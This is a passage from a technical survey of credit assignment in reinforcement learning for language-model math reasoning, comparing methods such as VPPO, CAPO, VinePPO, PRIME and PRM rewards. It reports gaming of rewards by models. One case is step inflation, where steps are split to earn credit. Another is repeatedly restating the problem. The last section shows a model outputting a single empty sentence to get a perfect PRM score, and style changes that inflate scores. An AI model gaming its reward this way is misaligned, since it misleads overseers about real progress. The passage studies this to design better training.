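B's opening is now barely penalized, while its error is penalized slightly more than before. Under GRPO, the reward and penalty for the opening that A and B share cancelled out. That opening now gains 0.33 in total, or 0.417 with the floor.

C's division still gets +0.417, the same as A's valid steps. VPPO checks for errors only in responses with wrong answers, so it never examines C. Partial credit for failures therefore still leaves lucky successes rewarded. It lowers C's advantage slightly by raising the group mean, but it lowers A's by the same amount.

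VPPO also works when every answer is wrong. If the group contains only B and D, the mean is 0.167. B's opening gets +0.33, while its false discount and all of D get −0.17. SGPO would give the false discount +1.

Rewarding the correct opening of a failed response could help a model keep more than one way of solving a problem, as one of the paper's examples shows. The task was to find the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. A correct response differentiated the top and bottom twice and got 1. A failed response expanded the functions as power series, which also works, but dropped a factor of one half when it combined the terms and got 3/2. An outcome reward discourages the whole series approach, while VPPO protects the four steps before the error.

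The researchers scored each step with the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues and treated the first step below 0.8 as the first error. On ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, this method placed the error too late 7.3% of the time and too early 25.0% of the time. They consider early detection harmless because every rewarded step is still valid. But it also penalizes the valid steps between the reported error and the real one as much as the error itself, which removes some of the benefit.

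### How much of a failed response is sound?

The case for partial credit depends on failed responses having openings worth rewarding. The researchers checked 3,000 failed responses that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote early in training. According to the PRM, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening averaged 34% of the steps.

These figures also show when VPPO's credit becomes positive. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and good prefixes average 34% of the length of its failed responses. The group mean is about *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 0.34. The prefix reward of 0.5 exceeds this mean, which makes the credit positive, only when *p* is below about 40%. On easier problems, good openings of failed responses still receive a small penalty unless the floor applies. Most of the positive credit therefore goes to hard problems, where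 outcome rewards are least informative.

Correct steps are only useful if they bring the model closer to an answer. To test this, *Save the Good Prefix* had a partly trained model attempt each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times, then extracted the good prefixes from its failed responses and had the model continue each one 32 times. On eight problems, all 32 full attempts failed but at least one continuation reached the correct answer. On one problem, at least one full attempt succeeded but no continuation did. The paper concludes that the model often fails on hard problems because it goes wrong partway through, even though it has the necessary knowledge.

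Extra sampling could explain much of this result. A problem with 32 failed responses can supply up to 32 prefixes, so the model may get 1,024 continuations after only 32 full attempts. In the paper, the same base model trained with GRPO solved 38.3% of AIME problems at least once with 32 attempts, 44.0% with 64 and 49.9% with 128. If each further doubling added about six points, going from 32 to 1,024 attempts would solve nearly nine more problems out of 30. The trend might level off before then, but extra attempts alone could produce roughly the same gain of eight problems. A fairer test would compare the continuations with the same number of new full responses, or with continuations from prefixes of other failed responses cut at random points.

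### The theoretical case for early credit

*Save the Good Prefix* proves that prefix rewards can reduce the number of attempts needed from exponential to nearly linear in the length of the solution. The proof concerns a problem with *H* steps and two choices at each step, where only one sequence of choices leads to the right answer. The model starts by choosing at random. To reach a success rate of 1 − ε with outcome rewards, it needs an expected number of attempts of at least the order of

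$$\frac{2^H}{\eta H}$$

where η is the learning rate. With a prefix reward of α, the number is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}$$

With 20 steps, random choices reach the answer about once in a million attempts, and the model learns nothing from outcome rewards until that happens. With prefix rewards, half of the first attempts earn credit for getting the first step right. The model soon takes that step reliably, which gives it many chances to learn the second step, and then each later step in the same way.

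The assumptions make the contrast much larger than it would be in practice. A language model doesn't choose at random, because earlier training has made some correct steps likely. Real problems usually have several valid solutions. The proof also assumes a perfect detector and leaves out the subtraction of the group mean, so a good prefix can never receive a penalty.

The model's most important assumption is that every valid step makes progress toward the answer. On the pens problem, a response could begin by correctly working out the price of 30 pens, which is valid but useless, and VPPO would still reward it. The theorem explains why rewarding progress helps, but detecting invalid steps doesn't show whether the valid ones make progress.

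### Gains on mathematics benchmarks

The researchers trained three models on MATH problems with α = 0.5 and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks, averaging accuracy over 16 responses per question:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

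VPPO beat standard GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The middle column is the fairer baseline because it drops the standard deviation, as VPPO does, and VPPO beat it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. About three quarters of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain over that baseline comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where its score rose from 6.7% to 12.9%.

VPPO also outperformed GRPO when models had many attempts at each problem, as one would expect if it preserves alternative approaches. With 128 attempts at each problem from two AIME competitions, the three models trained with VPPO solved 53.4%, 59.9% and 70.6% of the problems at least once, compared with 49.9%, 53.3% and 68.1% with GRPO. With 8 and 16 attempts, the non-thinking model did slightly worse with VPPO than with GRPO.

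For the smaller base model, setting the prefix reward α to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 made almost no difference, but 0.9 lowered the average to 33.0, which is worse than GRPO. At 0.9, a good start receives nearly as much reward as a right answer, so training does less to encourage correct finishes.

The floor raised the non-thinking model's average from 44.0 to 44.8 but lowered the two base models' averages by 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers suggest that stronger models write better prefixes, which deserve more protection. If so, it can be useful to penalize an opening that is valid but unpromising. The researchers chose between the versions using the same benchmarks they report, so some of the advantage may reflect that choice.

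How the PRM's output enters the reward seems to matter more. When the researchers mixed the PRM's average step score into each response's reward, all three models scored lower than with GRPO. They also compared VPPO with SGPO, which averaged 32.4, 35.0 and 43.1. That comparison is weak because their version of SGPO used a different formula, which gave even a failed response with a nearly perfect opening less than 0.0001.

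### Step inflation

VPPO asks the model to number its steps and uses the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on to divide the response. The model can therefore earn more credit by splitting its steps, without reasoning any better. Suppose the last step of response B had read "the price is 8 pounds and the discount is 25%, so 8 − 0.25 = 7.75". The step contains an error, so none of it earns credit. If the model splits it into three steps, the price and the discount rate join the good prefix, and only the subtraction is left out. B still makes the same mistake, but now has four valid steps out of five instead of two out of three.

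When the researchers rewarded the whole good prefix, the number of steps in the model's responses to AIME problems grew substantially during training. They call this step inflation. In one example, the model took 26 numbered steps to solve a problem about inverse functions, and step 13 repeated step 6. A model trained with the remedy described below solved the same problem in four steps.

SGPO's formula rewards the same behaviour. With the values used earlier, splitting B's last step would raise B's reward from 0.84 to 0.95. Chen and colleagues used the method only early in training and only for groups without a correct answer, which probably limits the incentive.

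VPPO's remedy is to leave the end of the good prefix unrewarded. Small steps split off from the faulty one then fall into this gap and earn nothing. The researchers tried three ways of setting its length on the smaller base model:

| Rewarded text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation) | 34.0 |
| Whole good prefix | 34.4 |
| Good prefix minus a tenth of the response's length | 34.5 |
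| Good prefix minus 200 tokens | 34.9 |
| Good prefix minus as many tokens as the prompt has | 35.4 |

Rewarding the whole good prefix improved on the baseline by only 0.4 points, so most of VPPO's gain on this model depended on shortening the prefix. The researchers don't have a principled reason for using the length of the prompt, and they acknowledge that it probably isn't the best choice everywhere.

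Shortening the prefix also means that the valid steps just before the error receive its full penalty, because the omitted tokens have a value of 0, like the error itself. Short responses can lose all their partial credit. B's two valid steps contain fewer tokens than the question about the pens, so the best-performing version of VPPO would give them no credit, and every token in B would again have an advantage of −0.5. The method suits long solutions in which the omitted section is a small part of the prefix.

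### Marking every wrong step

Finding only the first error is one way to use a judge. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO* (Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), had a general language model critique the whole response and list every wrong step. They collected four critiques and combined them, for example by keeping the steps that at least half of the critiques had marked. Each token's reward is

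$$R_t = 2r - e_t$$

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step. The program then normalizes these rewards across all tokens in the group.

Unlike VPPO, CAPO can lower the reward for a wrong step in a response that reaches the correct answer by luck. If the critic makes no mistakes, A's steps earn 2, C's division earns 1, B's valid steps earn 0 and its false discount earns −1. With equal step lengths, the group average is between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how many of D's steps the critic marks as wrong. CAPO still reinforces C's division, though less strongly than A's reasoning. It would penalize the division only if the average rose above 1, which requires most of the text in the group to come from correct responses. B's valid steps still have a negative advantage.

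On mathematics benchmarks, the best way of combining critiques beat GRPO by 1.7 to 3.6 points across four small models. The critics were at least about ten times larger than the models they trained, so this approach needs a much stronger model. But when a language model judged only the final answers, scores stayed close to GRPO's, which suggests that the critiques of individual steps caused the improvement.

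CAPO is also prone to something like step inflation. When Xie and colleagues set the penalty for wrong steps too high, the model wrote longer responses made of simple, correct steps and reached fewer right answers. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 5 lowered one model's score on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, from 23.9% to 16.6%. A model can avoid errors by attempting less, so the reward for the final answer must stay large enough to outweigh the penalties the model avoids by taking only easy steps.

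### Heavier penalties for early errors

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, argue that the position of an error matters too. They studied models that answer questions about medical images and found that responses with an earlier first error were more likely to end in a wrong answer. Their method, Medical Reasoning-aware Policy Optimization (MRPO), changes the advantages in failed responses. If a response has advantage *A* and *K* steps, step *k* receives

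$$\hat{A}_k = \begin{cases} +|A| & \text{if the step is valid} \\ -\exp\left(1 - \dfrac{k-1}{K-1}\right)|A| & \text{if it is invalid} \end{cases}$$

An invalid first step gets about 2.72 times the penalty of an invalid last one. If B's advantage is −1, its two valid steps get +1 each and its false discount gets −1. D's opening multiplication gets −2.72. If the judge accepts the discount calculation at the end of D, that step gets +1, even though it follows an error.

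On average, MRPO scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than GRPO on each of four models. Its effect on the reasoning was clearer. Before training, 58.6% of the responses examined had their first error in the first 40% of the steps. This fell to 21.6% with GRPO and 13.4% with MRPO. However, GPT-5-mini judged the steps both during training and in this analysis, so the models may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

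The judge also did not require a step to be valid. It accepted any step that agreed with a reference explanation or directly contributed to the right answer, and C's division could pass on the second ground. MRPO makes no separate adjustment for invalid steps in correct responses. Lucky successes lose some reward only because each response's total reward includes its share of valid steps. The total also includes a penalty for responses with fewer than four or more than ten steps, which should limit step inflation.

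### Correct work after the first error

MRPO rewards valid steps wherever they occur in a failed response, and CAPO at least exempts them from the penalty for wrong steps. VPPO penalizes everything after the first error, including any valid steps if the response recovers. Jung and colleagues found that when an untrained model made its first error in the first 60% of a response, the judge also marked about 65% to 73% of the remaining steps invalid, leaving roughly a third or less valid.

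If mathematics responses were similar, VPPO would penalize a substantial amount of correct work, around a fifth of a failed response. The good prefix averages about a third of the response, and a third of the remainder would also be correct. This is only a rough estimate because the tasks and the standards for a valid step were different.

Some of that work probably deserves little credit. D's discount calculation is correct, but it follows an error and the answer is still wrong. Rewarding the step might reinforce skill at calculating discounts, but it might also teach the model to continue confidently from a bad result. Steps after an error are also harder to label. The first error is more clearly defined, which is the main reason *Save the Good Prefix* gives for relying on it.

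The loss is more serious when a response repairs its own mistake. Suppose B corrects its false discount and gets 6 pounds, but then misreads that as the price of one pen and answers 72. A developer would want to encourage the correction, but VPPO penalizes it as much as the false discount. If the response had stopped at 6 pounds, the answer would have been correct, and VPPO would have rewarded the correction and the original mistake equally. On hard problems, where most responses fail, penalizing corrections could make a model less likely to correct itself. The experiments with VPPO give little evidence either way, because they limited responses to 4,096 tokens during training, far fewer than long self-correcting responses need.

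## How do learned critics divide credit between steps?

A learned critic bases each step's credit on how much that step changes the chance of a correct answer. A repair can therefore receive credit even after the first error, unlike in VPPO, which credits only the steps before that error.

The chance that a partial response will end correctly is its *value*, and a step's credit is the change in value. The table shows illustrative values for the pens problem:

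| Text | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: 12 / 3 = 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| B: 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| B: 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.70 |
| B: stops and answers 7.75 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| C: 12 / 2 = 6 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| C: stops and answers 6 | 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 |

The credits in each response add up to its reward minus the starting value. This total is −0.5 for B and +0.5 for C. B's valid steps gain credit even though the response fails, and the false discount receives nearly all the negative credit. If B had then written 8 × 0.75 = 6, its value might have risen from 0.05 to 0.95, giving the repair a credit of +0.90.

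C's division still earns more than B's two valid steps combined, because even a perfect critic credits progress by luck.

### How PPO trains a critic

In PPO, the critic usually starts as a copy of the model being trained, with the part that outputs token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number. For a response of *T* tokens with final reward *R*, training reduces the squared error

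$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

where *s*ₜ is the response up to token *t* and *V* is the critic's estimate. Every position in a response has the same target, 1 or 0. Squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average of its targets, so if 60% of the responses that begin with 12 / 3 = 4 end correctly, the critic should learn to output 0.6 at that point.

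Long responses soon diverge, so most partial responses appear only once in the critic's training data, each with a single label. The critic has to generalize from others that look similar.

PPO usually turns the critic's estimates into advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation. If δ is the change in value at each step, counting the final reward as the value at the end, the advantage is

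$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of what happens later counts towards a step. It makes a large difference to partial credit:

| Text in B | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 | +0.15 | −0.60 |
| 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 | −0.70 | −0.75 |

With λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the value before the step. The critic then serves only as a baseline, and B's valid steps are penalized for the later error. With λ = 0, those steps get the credit they earned only if the critic is accurate, because any mistake in its estimates directly affects the update.

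In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate these critics are. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH with PPO. To get a close estimate of the true value at each step, they had the model finish the partial response 256 times. The critic often gave high values to partial responses that almost always failed, and low values to ones that almost always succeeded. At first, few of its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, and the share rose to only about 65% by the end of training.

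Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic valued the best one highest. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response. They suggest that early steps resemble the critic's training data, while later steps vary too much for memorization to work.

The critic looked well trained by the standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards across the tasks. This may be because a critic can score well by recognizing which problems are easy, even if it can't tell good steps from bad ones within a response.

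### Fresh continuations instead of a critic

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling, which is possible because a language model can continue any partial response. At each step boundary, the current model generates *K* new continuations, usually nine, and the estimated value is the share that end correctly. The change in value from the start of a step to its end becomes the advantage of every token in that step. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train the model on them directly.

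VinePPO uses the same sampling that produces continuation labels for PRMs, but repeats it throughout training, so its values always reflect the current model.

The estimates are right on average for any *K*, but with nine samples they are still very noisy. With the values above, B's first step would appear to lower the chance of success about a quarter of the time, although it adds 0.10. The false discount would almost always show up as a large drop. VinePPO is therefore better at catching serious errors in a single response than at rewarding small gains, which become clear only over many responses.

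The noise seems tolerable in practice. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, probably because many partial responses almost always succeed or almost always fail. VinePPO also identified the best of five next steps much more reliably than the critic did.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods, and its lead was larger on MATH. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one. The comparison with PPO is convincing because only the value estimates differed and the other settings had been tuned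 for PPO.

The compute VinePPO needs grows quickly with response length. Suppose a response of 23,000 tokens has 100 steps. Nine continuations from each step, averaging half the length of the response, would take about 10 million tokens. Zhang also notes that feeding text back into a model doesn't restore the exact state of the original computation, which can add noise to estimates for individual tokens. VinePPO remains a good way to measure how well other methods assign credit, but its published results don't show that the compute it needs is practical for current reasoning models.

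### Progress for a different model

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a model's own progress to its outcome reward, to help good steps in failed responses, only makes the update larger on average. Over many attempts, the outcome reward already weights each step in proportion to its progress, much as GRPO's implicit scores do.

This is consistent with the VinePPO results. VinePPO helps because it gets a less noisy estimate of that progress from a limited number of responses. A developer needs information from another source to change the average direction of the update.

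Setlur and colleagues take it from a second model, which they call a *prover*. They measure how much each step changes the prover's chance of success, and credit the step with

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where *Q*^π is the chance that the model being trained succeeds after adding step *a* to partial response *s*, *A*^μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight. A valid step in a failed response can now gain credit if it would have helped the prover.

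A prover that succeeds from almost any point gives every step almost no credit, so the credit doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A prover that always fails has the same problem.

A convenient choice is the model itself with several attempts. If the model succeeds with probability *q* from some point, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. The table shows how this changes the credit for two steps:

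| Change in the model's chance | Own progress | Progress with 4 attempts | Progress with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.39 |
| 50% to 75% | +0.25 | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Giving the prover more attempts magnifies small amounts of progress on hard problems but hides progress on easier ones. When Setlur and colleagues used these scores to guide a search through partial responses from a 2-billion-parameter model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32.

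They also prove that, for a small update with learning rate η, the improvement in the model's success rate is at least of the order of

$$\eta\,\mathrm{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(A^{\mu}) + \mathrm{E}_a(A^{\mu}A^{\pi})\big]$$

where *A*^π is the model's own progress. The variance is large if the prover clearly separates the steps that the model might take. The other term is negative if the prover tends to benefit from steps that hurt the model. A good prover is therefore discriminating and not too different from the model, but it doesn't have to be stronger.

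A separate model, trained to predict the prover's progress, removed the need to sample from the prover throughout training. Reinforcement learning with these predictions beat training on an outcome reward model by more than 7% for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It also needed about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though they soon surpassed it. Accuracy with many attempts also improved, and the trained 2-billion-parameter model, combined with search, solved problems that the starting model hadn't solved in 256 attempts.

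These gains support giving credit inside failed responses, but they don't show that the credited steps are valid. Setlur and colleagues reject validity as the goal, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer.

### Step rewards from probability ratios

A scorer can also learn from outcomes alone and still produce a number for every token. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with two copies of a language model and trains one to predict whether responses are correct. The score for token *y*ₜ compares the two copies:

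$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the copy in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and β sets the scale. In training, the sum of the scores is used to predict whether the answer is correct. A sum of 0 means a 50% chance, and a sum of −3 means about 5%. Tokens that become more likely in the trained copy raise the predicted chance of success.

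*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a training method built on these scores. In each round, the model writes four responses per problem and a program checks the answers. The scorer learns from the new results, then scores every token in the same responses. Each token's advantage combines the scores from that token to the end of the response with an ordinary outcome advantage. The main benefit is that the scorer can be updated as the model changes, without anyone labelling steps.

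A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME for 240 steps averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained with outcome rewards alone. PRIME also reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Keeping the scorer up to date was essential, and its scores worked better as rewards than as estimates of value.

It is less clear that PRIME gives credit to the right steps. The scorer's loss depends only on a response's total score, so the scorer can divide that total between tokens in many ways. The advantage also includes later scores and the outcome, so B's valid steps would most likely still be penalized. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a scorer of this kind averaged only 23.8 on ProcessBench, or 25.4 when judged on each step's own tokens. A method that learns the value of each partial response did better. All the PRMs that Zhang,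 Zheng and colleagues trained scored much higher. Differences in models and data make that comparison rough, but PRIME's benefits probably don't come from finding errors precisely.

### Confidence in the known answer

During training, the program already knows the correct answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, use it to measure progress without a critic or extra continuations. They divide each response into segments, place the correct answer after each one, and read off the probability that the model assigns to it. If *C*ₖ is that probability after segment *k*, the segment's advantage is

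$$\hat{A}_k = r - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \alpha\,(C_k - C_{k-1})$$

with α = 1.2. One pass through the response is enough to get all the probabilities.

Suppose the model's confidence in "6 pounds" follows the values used earlier for B and C, and rises to 1 at the end of A. With all four responses in the group, the advantages are:

| Text | Outcome part | With confidence added |
|---|---|---|
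| A: 12 / 3 = 4 | +0.5 | +0.62 |
| A: 4 × 2 = 8 | +0.5 | +0.68 |
| A: 8 × 0.75 = 6 | +0.5 | +0.80 |
| B: 12 / 3 = 4 | −0.5 | −0.38 |
| B: 4 × 2 = 8 | −0.5 | −0.32 |
| B: 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 | −0.5 | −1.34 |
| C: 12 / 2 = 6 | +0.5 | +0.98 |

The error in B stands out, and B's valid steps lose less credit than before. They would gain credit if every response in the group had failed, because the outcome part would then be zero. But C's lucky division now gets more reinforcement than any valid step in A.

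Confidence could also make this problem worse because it measures how likely the model is to give the answer immediately, while value allows for further reasoning. Writing 12 / 3 = 4 might hardly change confidence, even if it makes eventual success more likely, but writing "6" for any reason could raise confidence at once.

GRPO-VPS raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Responses became 11% to 14% shorter. On MATH, the smaller model scored about 72% when the advantage combined outcome and confidence, 68.8% with outcome alone and 50.1% with confidence alone, so the confidence signal is useful only as a supplement to the outcome.

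Wang and colleagues also compared changes in confidence with human labels from PRM800K, leaving out neutral steps. Precision was about 0.74 for most of the models they tried, and F1 scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.80. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because if 73% of the sampled steps were correct, as in PRM800K overall, a scorer that accepted every step would get a precision of 0.73 and an F1 score of 0.84.

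The comparison between GRPO-VPS and PRIME doesn't settle which is better. The released PRIME model, which was trained on different data, averaged 50.1%. It did better than GRPO-VPS on MATH and OlympiadBench and much worse on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

*Pinpointing Crucial Steps* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each step by how much it raises the likelihood of the known answer. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for GRPO. But the researchers also changed the training problems and encouraged more varied responses, so the step scores may explain only part of the gain.

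Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, compare a model's token probabilities with and without access to a reference solution. When they trained the model without the solution to imitate its own predictions with it, accuracy peaked within 20 updates and then fell. The model had begun to cite a "reference solution" that it was no longer shown. To fix this, they use the outcome to determine whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the comparison only to set the size of the change. This prevents leakage, but a valid step in a failed response can never gain credit.

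### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards for individual steps can distract a model from the task. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received rewards for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect them repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state a number Φ, called its potential. For reasoning, a state is a partial response. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ must be

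$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on future rewards, which is 1 here. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, or for a language model, its probabilities for the next token. Any policy that was best under the original reward remains best after adding *F*, whatever potential one chooses. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless one knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

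The pens problem illustrates the proof, with the values in the first table as potentials and a potential of 0 for every finished response. B's extra rewards are +0.10, +0.15, −0.70 and −0.05. C's are +0.40 for the division and −0.90 for stopping. Both sets add up to −0.5, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. So C still beats B by 1, as it did under the outcome reward.

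For the same reason, these rewards can't guarantee valid steps. If A and C both reach the right answer, they earn equal totals with or without the extra rewards, even if a perfect proof checker supplies the potentials. Making C score lower than A requires a reward that changes the ranking, such as CAPO's penalty for wrong steps. Such a reward can also change the ranking in unwanted ways, as CAPO's did when its penalty was too large.

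Rewarding the value of each step, instead of the change in value, also breaks the rule. If a partial response has a value of 0.5, restating the question earns another 0.5 without changing that value. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded models with the prover's chance of success after each step, the models learned to begin with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" in every example the paper shows. One model then gave 104,005 as the number of ways to choose four people from 25, when the answer is 12,650. Correct answers would have earned more, but training got stuck before finding them. Rewarding the change in value removes the incentive to restate the question, because restating it doesn't change the value.

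The theorem doesn't fully cover the prover method or GRPO-VPS, though, because both add only a step's own progress to its advantage. Under the theorem, the step would also receive all later gains and losses, which would cancel the potential's effect on the average update. Leaving them out lets the prover influence which steps the model learns. It also removes the guarantee, so the prover's preferences must not conflict too strongly with the model's.

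### Separating skill from luck

A model can take a bad step and still reach the correct answer if it happens to recover. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) took responses with correct answers and inserted steps from which the model usually failed. A model trained to imitate these responses performed worse than it had before training, and often wrote more of these bad steps. An answer checker would have accepted every example, because the final answers were all correct.

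Training on wrong responses helped to undo the damage. The researchers collected eight wrong responses to each problem and sampled continuations from every step to find the first step with the lowest chance of success. They cut the wrong response off just after that step and trained the model to prefer a correct solution to it. In B, the cut would come after the false discount. This method improved the model as much as using eight times as much synthetic training data, while training on the model's own correct responses was equivalent to using twice as much.

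Comparing whole correct and wrong responses did not improve on the starting model, so the location of the penalty mattered. The location still wasn't exact, because the rejected text included the valid steps before the error. The penalty on those steps would cancel only if the correct solution began the same way.

This approach can identify a bad step even in a successful response. Suppose B had followed its false discount with "so the pens cost 6 pounds". The outcome reward would reinforce the false discount, but a critic would still give it −0.70 because most continuations from that point fail. However, the critic would also give the unexplained jump to 6 about +0.95. Mang and colleagues call this jump a miracle step, and a perfect critic would reward it more than any valid step in the response.

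Zhang defines a step's credit counterfactually, as the expected reward after that step minus the expected reward after a different step from the same point. If the alternatives are the model's own usual next steps, this difference equals the change in value. Zhang treats critics, process reward models (PRMs) and probability ratios as stand-ins for this quantity until someone checks them against real continuations, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for PPO.

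Mesnard and colleagues developed a related method for reinforcement learning in general in 2021. Their critic can use information from later in an attempt, as long as the action being judged didn't influence it. In a card game, for example, it could account for the cards dealt after a move, so a good move followed by bad cards wouldn't look like a mistake. When a model solves a mathematics problem, the luck comes from its own later choices rather than from outside events, and averaging over fresh continuations removes most of it.

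C's division passes this test because it doesn't need a lucky continuation. Replacing it with the model's usual openings lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 50%, so it keeps its credit of +0.40. To expose the coincidence, we have to change the problem. If the discount were 50%, 12 pens would cost 4 pounds, but dividing 12 by 2 would still give 6.

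## What happens when a model is trained to maximise step scores?

Unlike a critic, a PRM that judges validity could reject C's division in the pens problem even though it leads to the right answer. The obvious way to use this is to make the PRM's scores the reward, but training then makes any high-scoring text more likely, including text the PRM scores highly by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, defines it as exploiting flaws in a reward to score well without doing what people intended.

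PRMs accept many invalid steps even when no model is training on their scores. Training tests a PRM more severely because the model increasingly produces whatever steps the PRM accepts.

### Higher scores without better answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024. The only reward was a PRM's score, with no check of the final answer. They used two PRMs in separate runs. Skywork, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues looks for the first error, so the reward was its lowest score for any step.

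With the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy on the training problems peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the model learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Its score reached 1.0 within 100 updates, and its accuracy fell to zero.

To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, the researchers reworded the trained model's responses without changing the mathematics, then scored them again. The responses were to AIME 2025 problems, which the model hadn't trained on.

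| Responses | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. If the whole gain had come from better reasoning, rewording should have made little difference.

The comparison doesn't include reworded responses from the untrained model as a control. But in a separate test with a larger Skywork PRM, rewording lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, so the 43% probably reflects a style that the PRM scored more highly. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because rewording also preserves unsupported claims and impressive-looking calculations. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained model's reasoning as elaborate but flawed.

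### Do PRMs only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The training runs alone can't establish this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never solves AIME problems, so the PRMs had hardly any correct solutions to reward. An outcome reward would probably have left accuracy near zero too, since GRPO learns nothing when every response fails, but the experiment didn't include such a run.

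The Qwen PRM's score for the empty opening is also defensible, because the sentence contains no error. Even a perfect detector of invalid steps would give it the top score. The mistake was to reward the absence of errors without requiring an answer. A check of the final answer would have given the sentence a score of zero.

Tiwari and colleagues' tests without training give a mixed picture as well. They altered solutions or questions and measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, using 7-billion-parameter versions of both PRMs:

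| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen PRM usually penalized a false assumption heavily even in a fluent solution, which a PRM that detected only fluency would not do. It was much worse at detecting that a solution belonged to a different question. Skywork fits the researchers' description better, but their discussion doesn't always match these averages. It presents Skywork as the PRM that reliably detects a replaced question, although the Qwen PRM's average score drop was larger.

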